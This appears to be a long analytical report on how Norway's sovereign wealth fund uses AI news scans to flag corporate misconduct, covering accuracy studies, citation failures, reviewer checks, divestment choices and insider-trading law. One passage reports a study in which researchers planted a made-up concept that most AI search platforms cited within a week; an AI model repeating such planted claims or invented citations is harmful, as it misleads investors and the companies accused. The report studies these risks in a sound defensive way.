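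### How accurately models recognise misconduct

Researchers usually measure a system's accuracy by its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, and its recall, the share of real cases that it finds. A wide search tends to raise recall and lower precision.

*Aligning ESG Controversy Data with International Guidelines through Semi-Automatic Ontology Construction* (Iwata, Comte and colleagues, 2025) measured both on English-language news about companies. Several of the researchers work at RepRisk. They labelled 200 samples by hand for violations of each of the ten Global Compact principles. Of the resulting 2,000 yes-or-no decisions, 196 were yes. They then compared two methods. In the structured method, the model looked for 30 specific patterns, three per principle, and had to extract who did what to whom. In the simple method, it read the article and a short description of each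 principle, then decided directly whether the principle had been violated.

| Model and method | Violations found (of 196) | False flags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, structured | 80 | 62 | 56% | 41% |
| GPT-4.1, structured | 31 | 24 | 56% | 16% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, structured | 27 | 62 | 30% | 14% |
| GPT-4o mini, simple | 166 | 411 | 29% | 85% |

The simple method found twice as many violations as the structured one but raised more than six times as many false flags. Researchers often combine precision (P) and recall (R) into a score called F1, equal to 2PR/(P + R), which runs from 0 to 1. The structured method scores 0.47 and the simple one 0.43, so they are nearly equal on this measure. Iwata and colleagues prefer the structured method because its flags are more reliable. The simple method may be better for a first-day scan, because staff can reject false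 flags but won't see violations the model missed.

The researchers also report 91 percent accuracy for the structured method with GPT-4o mini, but a system that answered "no violation" every time would have scored 90 percent.

The results for NBIM's own themes were poor. With the structured method, GPT-4o mini found four of 14 forced-labour cases and raised three false flags, some perhaps because it mistook generally bad working conditions for forced labour. It found three of 16 corruption cases and raised eight false flags. The Global Compact has no separate principle on fraud. These numbers are too small to give reliable rates, and the comparison between models is even less reliable because the samples came from articles that GPT-4o mini had selected. All three models are well behind those available at the end of 2026, so a current system should do better.

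Dodig and colleagues tested models on news in Slovene, a small language. Economics students labelled 550 articles as positive, negative, neutral or irrelevant for a company's environmental, social and governance record, and the researchers kept 110 of them for the test. The scores below are F1 averaged over the four labels. The baseline is the score a system would get by always choosing the most common label.

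| Topic | Baseline | Best score | Best model | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 0.21 | 0.61 | Gemma 3 27B | Close to 0.8 |
| Social | 0.13 | 0.45 | gpt-oss 20B | 0.4 |
| Governance | 0.16 | 0.54 | SloBERTa | 0.2 |

Gemma 3 and gpt-oss are general language models small enough for an organisation to run on its own computers. They process the Slovene text directly and clearly beat the baseline, so even small models can get some useful information from local news without translation. But judging whether an article is negative is easier than extracting an allegation and its legal stage, and scores were lowest under the social heading, which includes labour problems.

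The last column helps to explain the low scores. It shows how closely 19 people agreed on the same ten articles. A 0 means they agreed no more than they would by chance, and a 1 means they agreed completely. They hardly agreed on governance, which includes corruption. Better models may not raise a model's governance score much, because the labels are uncertain. A fund that wants consistent flags has to define what counts as a governance problem before it can test whether a model finds one.

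SloBERTa, the best model on governance, is a small Slovene model that Dodig and colleagues trained further on their labelled articles. Pei, Vadlamannati and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in English in *Modeling and Detecting Company Risks from News*. They labelled 666 articles for seven kinds of company risk, such as supply chains and regulation, and models with extra training beat prompted general models, such as Llama 2, on most of these risks. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so newer general models may have closed the gap. Extra training also requires labelled articles in every language, which would be a lot of work for a fund that, according to King, invests in companies in 60 countries.

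Those three studies gave the models the articles to read. Chernakov and colleagues tested a whole search, from the query to the verdict, but on people rather than companies and only in English. Across three models, average risk scores were 0.02 to 0.03 for leading computer scientists, whom the researchers assumed to be innocent of financial crime, and 0.73 to 0.86 for people under US sanctions. The scores clearly separated the two groups, but the test was easy because searching for a sanctioned person's name is likely to bring up reports of the sanctions. The researchers also did not run a keyword search on the same names for comparison.

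People on regulators' watchlists, who had received fines, bans or warnings, were harder to identify. They averaged 0.17 to 0.18, not far above the 0.06 to 0.09 of politicians and other holders of public office. An average of 0.18 means that at most 36 percent of them scored 0.5 or more. Some may have done nothing very serious, so a low score is not always a mistake. But they probably resemble the food producer more than the sanctioned people do, because their problems are real and have received little newspaper coverage.

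A test closer to NBIM's task would use small companies whose labour or corruption scandals eventually became widely known, limit the search to what local outlets had published before then, and count how many of the companies the system flagged. It would also need similar companies without scandals, to measure how often the system flagged companies wrongly.

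## Checking a flag before acting on it

A flag can be wrong because the model misread an accurate source or because the source was false. A reviewer who only compares the summary with the article will catch a misreading but miss a false article. In the invented case of the food producer, a Tamil newspaper reported that workers at the company's canning plant had gone four months without pay. Even with a story this simple, the newspaper or the model could make several different errors.

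### How a flag can be wrong

The model may confuse two companies with the same name, and blame a food producer for a rice trader's tax fraud. An unfamiliar director or line of business is a warning sign that the model has the wrong company. Models also confuse much better-known names. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), includes a case found by journalists in which ChatGPT mixed up the Persian Gulf and the Gulf of Mexico.

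An allegation may also be true but out of date. The plant may have since paid its workers without the newspaper reporting it, so the old article still describes them as unpaid. In one of the toolkit's examples, Microsoft's Copilot told BBC journalists that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a page from 2006. People make similar mistakes. According to the Council on Ethics' *Work under the various criteria*, many published lists of companies linked to Israel's occupation of the West Bank include some whose links have ended. In some cases the council could not verify that a company did the business in question at all.

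Several reports may come from a single source. Perplexity, an AI search engine, credited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF with articles that RTBF had taken almost entirely from news agencies. Identical quotations and figures usually reveal the copying.

The summary may overstate what is in the article. Perplexity described surrogacy as banned in Czechia, where the law neither forbids nor permits it. A similar error about the food producer would present the labour office's inquiry as a criminal charge, or late wages as forced labour. This is probably the easiest error to miss, because the link works, the company is right and most of the summary is accurate.

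AI models sometimes cite sources that do not exist. ChatGPT cited articles it attributed to the Portuguese broadcaster RTP that RTP's online team had never published. A dead link alone doesn't prove a model invented the page, since newspapers also move and delete articles.

Finally, somebody may have planted the accusation. A competitor could gain from a false story, and so could a trader betting that the share price will fall. The page carrying it would still exist, name the right company and match the summary. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) published a concept they had made up, and eight of ten AI search platforms cited it within seven days. The concept had no earlier coverage to contradict it, and a company with only a few articles about it may be almost as vulnerable to a false story. But the researchers did not test accusations against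 companies, and they do not claim that anyone can reliably steer any answer they like.

### How often AI citations fail

In the broadest test, journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated more than 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. According to the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), 31 percent of the answers had serious sourcing problems and 20 percent had major inaccuracies. Gemini had a significant problem of some kind in 76 percent of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant.

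In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested only whether the web addresses cited by ten AI systems exist. They looked up the dead addresses in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted an address as invented if the archive had no copy. Depending on the system, between 5 and 18 percent of all cited addresses did not work, and between 3 and 13 percent counted as invented. The archive misses some real pages, probably including many from small local newspapers, so a reviewer should be more cautious about calling a Tamil link invented than an English one.

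Dead links are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links, the share of dead links in their answers fell from 5–16 percent to under 1 percent. Software could not classify another 10 to 20 percent of the links, often because a site had a paywall or blocked automated visits. A person with a browser can open most of those.

A working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 130 research questions and had another model compare each cited claim with the linked page. For the leading commercial models, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported only 39 to 77 percent of the claims, depending on the model.

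The researchers also varied how many searches and other tool calls two of the models could make. The table shows the share of claims that the cited page supported.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

This is a concern for Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), whose first-day scan searches further when it finds a possible risk. A flag on a serious matter may therefore have a less reliable summary than a flag on a minor one. But the scores are probably somewhat too harsh, because the researchers' software applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, including some the citation may not have been meant to support.

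*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined where errors enter three open-source research systems, in which separate components search, take notes and write the report. Components that condensed one document at a time made mistakes in 1 to 15 percent of the sampled passages, compared with 62 percent for a component in Nvidia's AI-Q system that summarised all the pages from a search together. In AI-Q, most errors by the components closest to the search were statements that their input did not support, while most errors by the component that wrote the final report were citation errors. The model that judged the passages agreed with human reviewers only 76 percent of the time, but the difference in error rates is still large enough to suggest summarising articles individually. A small company may have only a handful of relevant articles, so a scan could summarise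 each one and show the reviewer those summaries alongside the combined one.

In the most recent of these measurements, *Does the Citation Matter?* (September 2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues put 3,611 health questions to Google and studied its AI Overviews, the summaries above the search results. They estimate that the cited page supported about 57 percent of the cited statements. They also graded the answers against criteria written by doctors and found no relationship between an answer's accuracy and how well its citations supported it. Even if a reviewer confirms that the summary matches the article, the article may therefore be wrong or leave out something important.

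None of these figures is an error rate for NBIM's scan. The researchers tested general questions, and most of the models they used are older than those available at the end of 2026. NBIM can also design its tool for a single task. But the studies all show that a reviewer cannot take a citation as proof of the sentence it follows.

### How many flags would be right

NBIM publishes no error rates, so this calculation assumes that a scan catches 90 percent of the companies with a real problem and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. The table applies these rates to the 423 companies that NBIM pre-screened in 2025, as a stand-in for a year's new holdings, and to a portfolio of 7,000 companies.

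| | New companies | Whole portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Companies scanned | 423 | 7,000 |
| Companies with a real problem (assumed) | 20 | 70 |
| Correct flags | 18 | 63 |
| False alarms | 20 | 347 |
| Total flags | 38 | 410 |
| Share of flags that are right | 47% | 15% |

The scan is equally good in both columns, but its flags are less reliable in the second because only 1 percent of companies there have a real problem, compared with nearly 5 percent in the first. This leaves more companies without a problem for each company with one. If p is the share of companies with a real problem, r the share of those that the scan catches and f the share of the others that it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are correct is pr/(pr + (1 − p)f).

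The assumption of 20 real cases among the new companies is plausible, because Norges Bank Investment Management decided to sell or avoid 17 of the 423 companies after pre-screening them. But pre-screening comes before the scan and removes some of the problems the scan might have found. If it had already removed 17 of the 20 cases, the scan would catch two or three of the remaining cases and still raise about 20 false alarms, so only about one flag in eight would be right. The real effect is probably smaller, because pre-screening looks mainly at risks in a company's business model, while the scan looks for reported misconduct.

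Reducing false alarms improves the accuracy of the flags much more than catching the last few real cases. If the scan wrongly flagged only 1 percent of innocent companies, 82 percent of its flags on new companies and 48 percent of its flags across the portfolio would be right. If it caught every real case but still wrongly flagged 5 percent of innocent companies, the proportion of correct flags would rise only to 50 percent for new companies and 17 percent across the portfolio.

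A scan with many false alarms can still be useful. The 410 flagged companies include 63 with a real problem, whereas 410 picked at random from the portfolio would include about four. At an hour per flag, one person could check them all in about eleven weeks. A flag is therefore worth investigating, but it is weak grounds for selling the company's shares. If NBIM repeated the scan every quarter, it would also need a record of rejected flags, so that staff didn't spend much of their time rejecting the same ones again.

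### The cases a scan misses

At the same assumed rates, the scan misses two of the 20 problem companies among the new holdings and seven of the 70 in the portfolio. The 90 percent catch rate is optimistic, because the more selective method found few of the forced-labour cases in the test by researchers at RepRisk and elsewhere.

Problems that nobody has made public would lower the rate further. If the problems at half of the 70 companies had never appeared in any public source, a scan that caught 90 percent of the rest would find about 32 companies, or 45 percent of the total.

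Unreported cases may be especially common in labour matters. The Council on Ethics' *The Council's activities, 2015–2025* explains that poor working conditions are often socially accepted, so the media often miss them. The council believes that press freedom has narrowed in some places over the past decade and that journalists, consultants and campaigners elsewhere face greater threats to their safety. Its own information services now cover more languages and companies, but it is not sure that the underlying information has grown or improved. Language models can likewise read more of what local reporters publish, but they cannot make up for factory visits that reporters no longer make.

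The council expects AI to make information easier to gather and compile, but also easier to manipulate, so it concludes that checking sources will matter more than before. It has a similar concern about social media, which has given it more information, but information that no editor has vetted.

Missed cases are hard to study because they never reach a reviewer. In the example, the scan would miss seven problem companies among the roughly 6,590 it did not flag, so a random sample of 100 unflagged companies would have only about a one in ten chance of including any of them. NBIM would learn more by having people examine unflagged companies in industries and countries where abuse is common.

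Staff should also not treat "no reports found" as evidence of good working conditions. Perplexity made the same mistake in another of the toolkit's examples, when it found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about an alleged gesture by Elon Musk and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not made it.

### How the Council on Ethics investigates

The Council on Ethics has been unable to recommend new exclusions since November 2025, but it still investigates companies and can look in places that no journalist has visited. It often hires consultants to examine working conditions at factories and plantations. The consultants generally cover several companies in the same industry or country, so the council can compare them.

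In India, the council investigated companies where 90 percent of the workers were migrants from other parts of the country. It learned from interviews and documents that almost none of them had a formal contract, and that they had to work long hours and could not join a union. It also uncovered serious harassment of women. In 2025, it began studying shoe manufacturers, and it aims to examine every one that the fund owns in certain high-risk countries. Factory inspections and interviews at the few manufacturers covered so far have not revealed abuses severe enough to justify exclusion. A news search could not have established this, because finding no reports of abuse is much weaker evidence than inspecting the factory.

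The council cannot investigate on site in the Gulf states because of security concerns, so it relies there on reports from reliable media and credible campaign groups. A language model would find much the same material, and the council's advantage is mainly that it knows which sources to trust.

The Council on Ethics also normally contacts a company several times before reaching a conclusion, starting with a letter of questions, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. In 2025 it assessed 363 companies, was in contact with 76 and met 24. Under the guidelines in force until November 2025, a company facing exclusion for its conduct could comment on the draft recommendation.

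Few cases lead to a recommendation. The council opened 261 new cases in 2025 and closed 174 of them without making a recommendation or passing information to Norges Bank. By the end of the year, eight had led to a recommendation to exclude and one to a confidential risk assessment. Not all the closed cases were false alarms, because the council acts only on serious abuses that seem likely to continue.

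With nine staff and a budget of about 20 million kroner, the council could not investigate 7,000 companies in this way. NBIM does not need to meet the council's standard of proof for every small holding. It would make sense to scan every company and inspect only those where the potential harm is greatest or the public record is thinnest.

### A procedure for reviewers

Five checks would catch most of the errors described above. In the case of the food producer, they might go as follows.

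1. Open the original article and read it to the end. The reviewer compares each sentence of the summary with the Tamil text or a fresh translation, and looks for a denial or for legal details that the model left out.
2. Confirm the company. The plant's name, address and directors should match the food producer's annual report. The reviewer also needs to know who owned the plant when the workers went unpaid, since the food producer may have bought it later.
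3. Find an independent source. A labour office record or an interview by a second reporter would count, but ten reprints of the first article would not. If there is nothing else, the reviewer should find out who runs the website and whether its earlier reports were reliable.
4. Date the event. A recent article may describe an old dispute, so the reviewer needs to know when the plant stopped paying and what has happened since.
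5. Ask the company. A useful question would be when each worker received the missing wages, and whether the company can show the payment records.

The fifth check needs some scepticism. The Council on Ethics has found that companies with good written policies do not always follow them, so it asks for evidence such as action plans and whistleblowing reports. It also believes that a company's failure to respond may increase the ethical risk, though a very small company may not reply simply because nobody there deals with investors' letters.

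Software can help with the first three checks by testing links, grouping copies and comparing names. An experienced analyst could probably finish the first four in an hour or two if the records are online. A company may take weeks to reply, and an investor who hopes to sell before the market reacts may not want to wait.

### Whether reviewers trust the summary too much

NBIM promises that people will review the information before it acts, and its staff use the daily AI assessments to judge whether an allegation is financially material. That is a separate question from whether the allegation is true, since an investor can lose money on a false story if enough other investors believe it. NBIM has not described how staff establish whether an allegation is true.

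The published results do not include the number of flags that reviewers reject. In 2025, NBIM analysed 200 companies through its daily news monitoring and decided to sell or avoid 18 of them. NBIM may have believed allegations against some of the other 182 and chosen to talk to those companies instead, so the 182 were not necessarily false alarms. NBIM lists "no action" as a possible outcome of the process but does not say how many cases end that way.

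Human review is more useful if the reviewers are prepared to disagree with the model, but research on whether people do this is discouraging. Agnoli and colleagues note that people who see an AI Overview rarely check it against its sources. MIT News described an experiment on AI guidance about news in which researchers classified a fifth of the participants as having drifted from relying on themselves to passively accepting the AI's advice.

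*Bias in the Loop* reports an experiment with a task much closer to NBIM's. The researchers showed tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports to 2,784 people and asked them to accept or reject the values an AI had extracted. The researchers warn that reviewing automated suggestions can trigger biases that make the work worse.

Warnings about AI errors help in some cases. Researchers at Boston University told students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths, according to Scientific American. The students then checked its summaries significantly more often, but the warning made no significant difference to how often they checked its maths. Some explained that they already trusted AI with maths, and others blamed the time limit. Lawyers keep filing court documents with citations that an AI invented, even though they have professional reasons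 to be careful.

NBIM's analysts may do better than students, since they know the subject and their decisions involve real money. But their chief executive strongly promotes AI, and a flag loses value with every day they spend checking it, so they may accept flags too easily. They may also reject too many. If only 15 percent of flags are right, a reviewer who has rejected a dozen in a row may reject a correct one out of habit.

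Two changes could reduce both risks. Before they see the model's summary, reviewers could read the key passage of the original article and write down what they think it establishes. NBIM could also slip invented flags with known faults and some real past cases into the daily list, then count how many of each the reviewers get right.

Tests of this kind would matter more if NBIM let AI agents make some decisions, as its officials expect it to. Kirkeberg, its head of machine learning and AI, told Reuters that staff would then "just monitor" what the agent does, according to Cyprus Mail. A researcher quoted in Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), an article about AI in schools, complained that people tend to assume human oversight works instead of testing it. NBIM has not published tests of its own reviewers.

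## Deciding whether to sell, talk to the company or wait

Most of the companies that worry Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) stay in the fund. According to its report *Responsible investment 2024*, NBIM rated 265 companies' exposure to sustainability risks as high in that year's quarterly monitoring. It put 218 of them on a monitoring list, talked to 43 and decided to sell or avoid four.

### The options

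NBIM can take no action, keep watching the company, tell other teams, talk to the company, inform the Council on Ethics or consider a risk-based divestment. Its choice depends on the level of risk, the size and history of the holding, the company's weight in the benchmark and NBIM's relationship with the company.

Suppose reviewers have confirmed that the invented Indian food producer withheld four months' wages from workers at its canning plant. The fund could reasonably take no action if the company had since paid everyone and replaced the plant's managers. It could monitor the company and wait if the labour office was due to rule soon, although it would remain exposed to the risk in the meantime. Telling colleagues takes almost no effort and could stop a portfolio manager from buying more of the shares that week.

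Talking to the company works best where NBIM has some influence. It would probably have little if it owned 1.5 percent of the food producer and the founding family owned more than half. NBIM gives priority to its largest holdings and to companies with heightened risks. It reports that in 2025 it discussed human rights at 84 meetings, with companies that made up 19 percent of the value of its shares. Its holdings in those companies were worth an average of at least 34 billion kroner each. Holdings in the 135 companies it had sold or avoided over human rights by the end of 2024 would have been worth about 96 million kroner each. Many of the meetings were probably routine and did not follow a flag, but the gap suggests that NBIM mostly talks to large companies and sells small ones.

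The Council on Ethics could add evidence, for example by having consultants interview the canning workers. But it can't currently recommend new exclusions, so it may return any case NBIM passes to it.

A risk-based divestment also bars NBIM's portfolio managers from buying the company's shares again. NBIM typically uses it for smaller investments, after finding systematic mismanagement, and when talking to the company has failed or seems unlikely to work. Late payrolls at three plants would probably count as systematic, though a single one at one plant might not. If a company's conduct raises serious concerns about market integrity, NBIM may also consider legal action.

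### Whether the problem is financially material

NBIM considers a risk high if it believes that a company could lose long-term market value by mismanaging social and environmental issues. It has not published a threshold in kroner or percent, so the test leaves a lot to judgement.

Suppose the food producer is worth 20 billion rupees and owes 300 workers four months' back pay, at 15,000 rupees a month each. The back pay comes to 18 million rupees, less than 0.1 percent of the company's value, which is no reason to sell. But the United States bans imports made with forced labour, and American supermarkets might buy a third of the company's output. If there is a 10 percent chance of a ban that would cut the company's value by 30 percent, the expected loss is 3 percent of its value, more than 30 times the back pay.

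The analyst also has to judge how much of this the share price already reflects. If every investor knows about the unpaid wages, the price has probably already fallen and NBIM gains little by selling. A problem reported only in a Tamil newspaper is less likely to have lowered it.

NBIM first estimates a company's risk with a model that rates risk by country and industry, on the assumption that a company's main market and sector indicate the problems it is likely to face. This is a practical way to rank thousands of companies, but it can't replace evidence about the company itself.

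A terrible abuse at a tiny subsidiary of a very large group might hardly affect the group's value, and NBIM would then have little financial reason to sell, however strong the moral case.

### How a sale uses up room to deviate

When NBIM sells its shares in a company for financial reasons, the company stays in the benchmark index, so each sale can widen the gap between the fund's return and the benchmark's. The Ministry of Finance limits the expected size of that gap, measured as expected relative volatility, or tracking error.

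The limit is 1.25 percentage points. The fund's return should therefore differ from the benchmark's by more than that in only one year out of three, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Risk management*. The ministry raised the limit from 1 point in 2016, IPE reported, and the *Executive summary* of the Norwegian government's March 2026 white paper confirms that it will stay at 1.25 for now.

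NBIM was using only 0.4 points of its limit at the end of 2025. Sales of risky companies count toward the same limit as all its other departures from the benchmark, including buildings and wind farms, which are not in the benchmark. Norges Bank explained in a 2025 letter to the ministry that unlisted property uses a disproportionate share of the limit. The bank also leaves part of the limit unused because the measure rises in turbulent markets even if the fund's holdings stay the same.

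By a rough calculation, the sales add little to the fund's deviation from its benchmark. By the end of 2024, NBIM had made 575 divestment decisions, and the shares involved would have been worth 60 billion kroner, or 0.3 percent of the fund. If the return on these shares as a group typically differs from the benchmark's by 15 percentage points a year, they contribute 0.3 percent of that, or about 0.046 points. Unrelated deviations a and b combine as √(a² + b²), so combining 0.046 with other deviations of 0.41 gives 0.413.

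Selling a very large company would use much more of the limit. If a company made up 3 percent of the fund and its return typically differed from the benchmark's by 25 percentage points, leaving it out would contribute 0.75 points. Combined with the same 0.41, the total would be 0.85, about two thirds of the limit. NBIM could still sell, but that one decision would use more of the limit than everything else combined.

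Norges Bank's Executive Board also requires at least 60 percent of the share portfolio to overlap with the benchmark. The overlap was 87 percent at the end of 2025, so this limit does not restrict sales of small companies either. For small companies, NBIM's main constraints are probably evidence and staff time.

### What NBIM decided in 2025

NBIM decided to sell or avoid 58 companies in 2025, up from 49 in 2024. It also started or continued talks with 73 companies because of its risk monitoring.

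| Check | Analysed in 2025 | Sold or avoided in 2025 | Share | Sold or avoided in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-screening | 423 | 17 | 4.0% | 27 |
| Quarterly monitoring | 695 | 1 | 0.1% | 4 |
| Daily monitoring | 200 | 18 | 9.0% | 12 |
| Thematic assessment | 281 | 22 | 7.8% | 6 |

Quarterly monitoring led to only one sale, perhaps because it mostly covers companies that NBIM has examined several times. Daily monitoring starts from a specific incident, and thematic studies start from markets and sectors that NBIM already considers risky, so it makes sense that both led to sales more often.

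The reasons for the sales changed between the two years.

| Topic | Sold or avoided in 2024 | Sold or avoided in 2025 | Reversed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | 15 | 19 | 2 |
| Climate change | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Biodiversity and ecosystems | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Consumer interests | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Human capital (treatment of staff) | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Anti-corruption | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Children's rights | Not listed | 2 | 0 |
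| Water management | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Tax and transparency | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Other | 8 | 15 | 1 |

Forced labour has no row of its own and could fall under human rights or human capital. Fraud could fall under "other" or under anti-corruption, which also covers poor corporate governance. NBIM's human rights criteria include exposure to markets where violations are a significant risk, so the human rights row doesn't count only proven abuses, and some of the 19 companies may have been sold mainly because of where they operate.

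In 2025, NBIM reversed 14 divestments, which allowed its portfolio managers to invest in those companies again. The companies included healthcare facility operators and pulp and paper makers, and NBIM's original reasons for divesting ranged from patient abuse to aggressive tax avoidance. According to the previous year's report, NBIM divested from 17 companies between 2021 and 2024 because of their tax risk, and by 2024 four of them had improved enough to return.

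Since 2012, NBIM has made 633 divestment decisions and reversed 39 of them, or about 6 percent. The rate may be low because the companies rarely improve or because NBIM rarely looks at them again. It has less reason to recheck a tiny company it no longer owns than one it still holds.

### Why the counts cannot isolate the effect of AI

In 2021, during the first months of pre-screening, NBIM avoided nine of the 442 companies it assessed (2 percent), IPE reported. It avoided 5 percent in 2024 (27 of 533) and 4 percent in 2025. The total number of companies sold or avoided was 86 in 2023, according to Gulf News' *Norway's $1.8 trillion fund quit 49 companies for ESG risk in 2024*. The total fell to 49 in 2024 and then rose to 58.

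The rise in 2025 came mostly from thematic studies, which led to 16 more sales than the year before. The number of such sales depends heavily on which topics NBIM chooses to study. Pre-screening depends on which companies enter the benchmark, and the planned removal of small emerging-market companies should change the mix of companies that enter.

NBIM also changed what it counts. For daily monitoring in 2024, it reported 111 companies with high exposure to risk and sold 12 of them (11 percent). For 2025, it reported 200 companies "analysed" and sold or avoided 18 of them (9 percent). The two percentages are not comparable because the groups are different. The 73 dialogues in 2025 came from all the checks together, while the 43 in 2024 came from quarterly monitoring alone.

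The four older checks account for all 58 decisions, so NBIM must have either counted any early sales prompted by the first-day scan under one of those checks or left them out of the total.

Seventeen of the 58 companies had entered the benchmark during the year, and NBIM also lists 17 under pre-screening. These are probably the same companies, in which case none of the other 41 was new to the benchmark. The early sales might then have involved companies that portfolio managers had picked themselves. Alternatively, NBIM may have counted some early sales under pre-screening, or managers may have sold shares without a formal divestment decision.

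The year 2024 is not a clean comparison either, because the risk team was already using Claude daily by November. AI could also be very useful without changing the number of sales, if it helps NBIM find the same bad companies sooner. NBIM could measure the effect by recording, for each decision, where it first learned of the problem and when.

### Who decides

NBIM makes these decisions without involving the ministry or Norges Bank's Executive Board. It has not disclosed which of its managers must approve a sale or what happens if the risk team and a portfolio manager disagree.

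Leaving the board out probably makes selling faster. Speed has also become a political concern, because the ministry has asked Norges Bank to respond more quickly when conditions in a country change suddenly, for example because of a war.

NBIM does not name the companies. Tangen explained in 2021 that these are investment decisions, unlike exclusions based on the Council on Ethics' advice. According to NHH, the committee that reviewed the ethical framework wants exclusions and the reasons for them to remain public. If the Storting also accepts the committee's plan to let Norges Bank decide when to exclude a company, the bank will be able to drop the same company either publicly or confidentially.

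### When trading on obscure information is lawful

Selling on news from a public source is generally not insider trading, even if other investors haven't heard the news yet. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, which Norway also applies, bans trading on inside information, which is precise information about a company or its securities that is not public and would probably have a significant effect on the price. A newspaper story is public even if few investors can read the language. According to the regulation's preamble, research based on public data is not in itself inside information, so an investor can trade on its own research without publishing it.

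Britain's Financial Conduct Authority gives the example of a train passenger who sees a factory on fire and tells a broker to sell shares in the company that owns it. The passenger has done nothing wrong, because the fire was a public event. By the same reasoning, a fund may use expensive software to find a story that others could also have found.

In the United States, trading on non-public information is illegal mainly when somebody breaches a duty of trust or confidence, and reading a newspaper doesn't breach one. India's rules are stricter in that they don't count unverified events reported in the media as generally available information, so a fund would want local legal advice before selling its shares in the food producer because of one article.

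Talking to the company can make it illegal for NBIM to trade the shares. Suppose NBIM asks about the unpaid wages and the finance director replies that the police will charge the chairman next week. That is probably inside information, and NBIM would have to stop trading the shares until the news became public. It might have to stop even if it had already planned to sell because of the newspaper story, since it would struggle to prove that the director's answer had not influenced the sale.

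Asking the company, the last of the five checks for reviewers, could therefore stop the fund from selling its shares. Selling first avoids this risk, but NBIM then has to decide without hearing the company's side. A sensible compromise is to ask only about what the newspaper published and to say at the start of the meeting that NBIM does not want inside information.

Some investors reduce the problem of inside information by separating the staff who meet companies from those who trade. That would be difficult for NBIM, whose portfolio managers attended 3,078 company meetings in 2025. NBIM also receives information from campaign groups, and an unpublished report from one could count as inside information if it were likely to move the company's share price.

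AI tools could mix public and confidential information without anyone noticing. If a risk-screening tool searched notes from past company meetings, as NBIM's meeting assistant does, a flag could combine a public article with something a director had said in confidence. NBIM describes the first-day scan as a search of public information. Keeping a dated copy of every source would help NBIM show later that a sale had a lawful basis.

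The fund may also use its knowledge that it is about to sell, because carrying out one's own trading plan is not in itself insider dealing under the law. However, telling another trader about a large planned sale could be illegal.

### What officials plan to leave to AI

For now, people make the investment decisions because the AI tools still make errors. Kirkeberg expects NBIM to eventually let some agents make limited decisions on their own under human supervision, Cyprus Mail reported in April 2026.

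Tangen saw less need for this than at firms that have automated their investing, because the fund invests for the long term. The one exception he named to the human approach was NBIM's use of AI to analyse when to trade, which reduces its transaction costs. AI may therefore already influence the timing of a sale after people have decided to sell.

Ida Wolden Bache, the governor of Norges Bank, told parliament in May 2026 that AI had improved decision-making in the fund and lowered its transaction costs, but that malicious actors could use it too. She said the Executive Board had focused on operational resilience and emphasised that the bank must use AI responsibly. She did not say what that requires, such as whether a person must approve every sale.

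NBIM has not said which decisions it might hand over to AI agents first. An agent could add companies to the monitoring list, since a mistake there is easy to undo. Even a mistaken sale of a small holding need not be very expensive. If NBIM sold shares worth 100 million kroner and later bought them back, at an assumed trading cost of 1 percent each way, it would lose about 2 million kroner, or more if the share price had risen in the meantime and less if it had fallen.

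Making the same mistake across many companies would be more serious than making it once. An agent that misunderstood one legal term could sell the fund's shares in dozens of companies in the same country on the same day. Automatic selling would also give traders a stronger reason to plant false stories, since the fund's sale could push the share price down.

A safer first step would be to let the agent pause purchases of a flagged company until a person has reviewed the evidence. The pause would keep the fund from adding to a risky holding without letting a false story trigger a sale.

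## Measuring whether early sales avoided losses

A sale may not have saved the fund money even if the share price later fell. The fund put the proceeds into other shares, which may also have fallen, and it paid trading costs.

### The right comparison

The gain from a sale is V × (a − s) − c. V is the value of the holding on the day of the sale, s is the share's return after the sale, a is the return over the same period on what the fund held instead, and c is the cost of trading. Suppose NBIM sells a $7.5 million holding in the invented Indian food producer and pays 1 percent in trading costs. Over the next year the share loses 30 percent while the fund's other shares gain 10 percent. The gain is 40 percent of $7.5 million, or $3 million, less $75,000 in trading costs, which leaves $2.925 million.

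That $3 million may have little to do with the canning workers' unpaid wages. If similar Indian food companies lost 25 percent over the year, 35 of the 40 points came from holding less of a weak sector and only 5 from this company in particular. Comparing the share with the fund's other holdings shows whether the fund made money, but comparing it with similar companies gives a better idea of whether the flag contained useful information.

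The AI scan accounts only for the part of the avoided loss that came from selling sooner. Without it, NBIM might have sold the same shares a few weeks later, after a vendor's alert. If the shares lost 10 points against the market before the alert and 30 points after it, the older checks would have avoided three-quarters of the $3 million loss anyway, and the scan would have saved the remaining $750,000.

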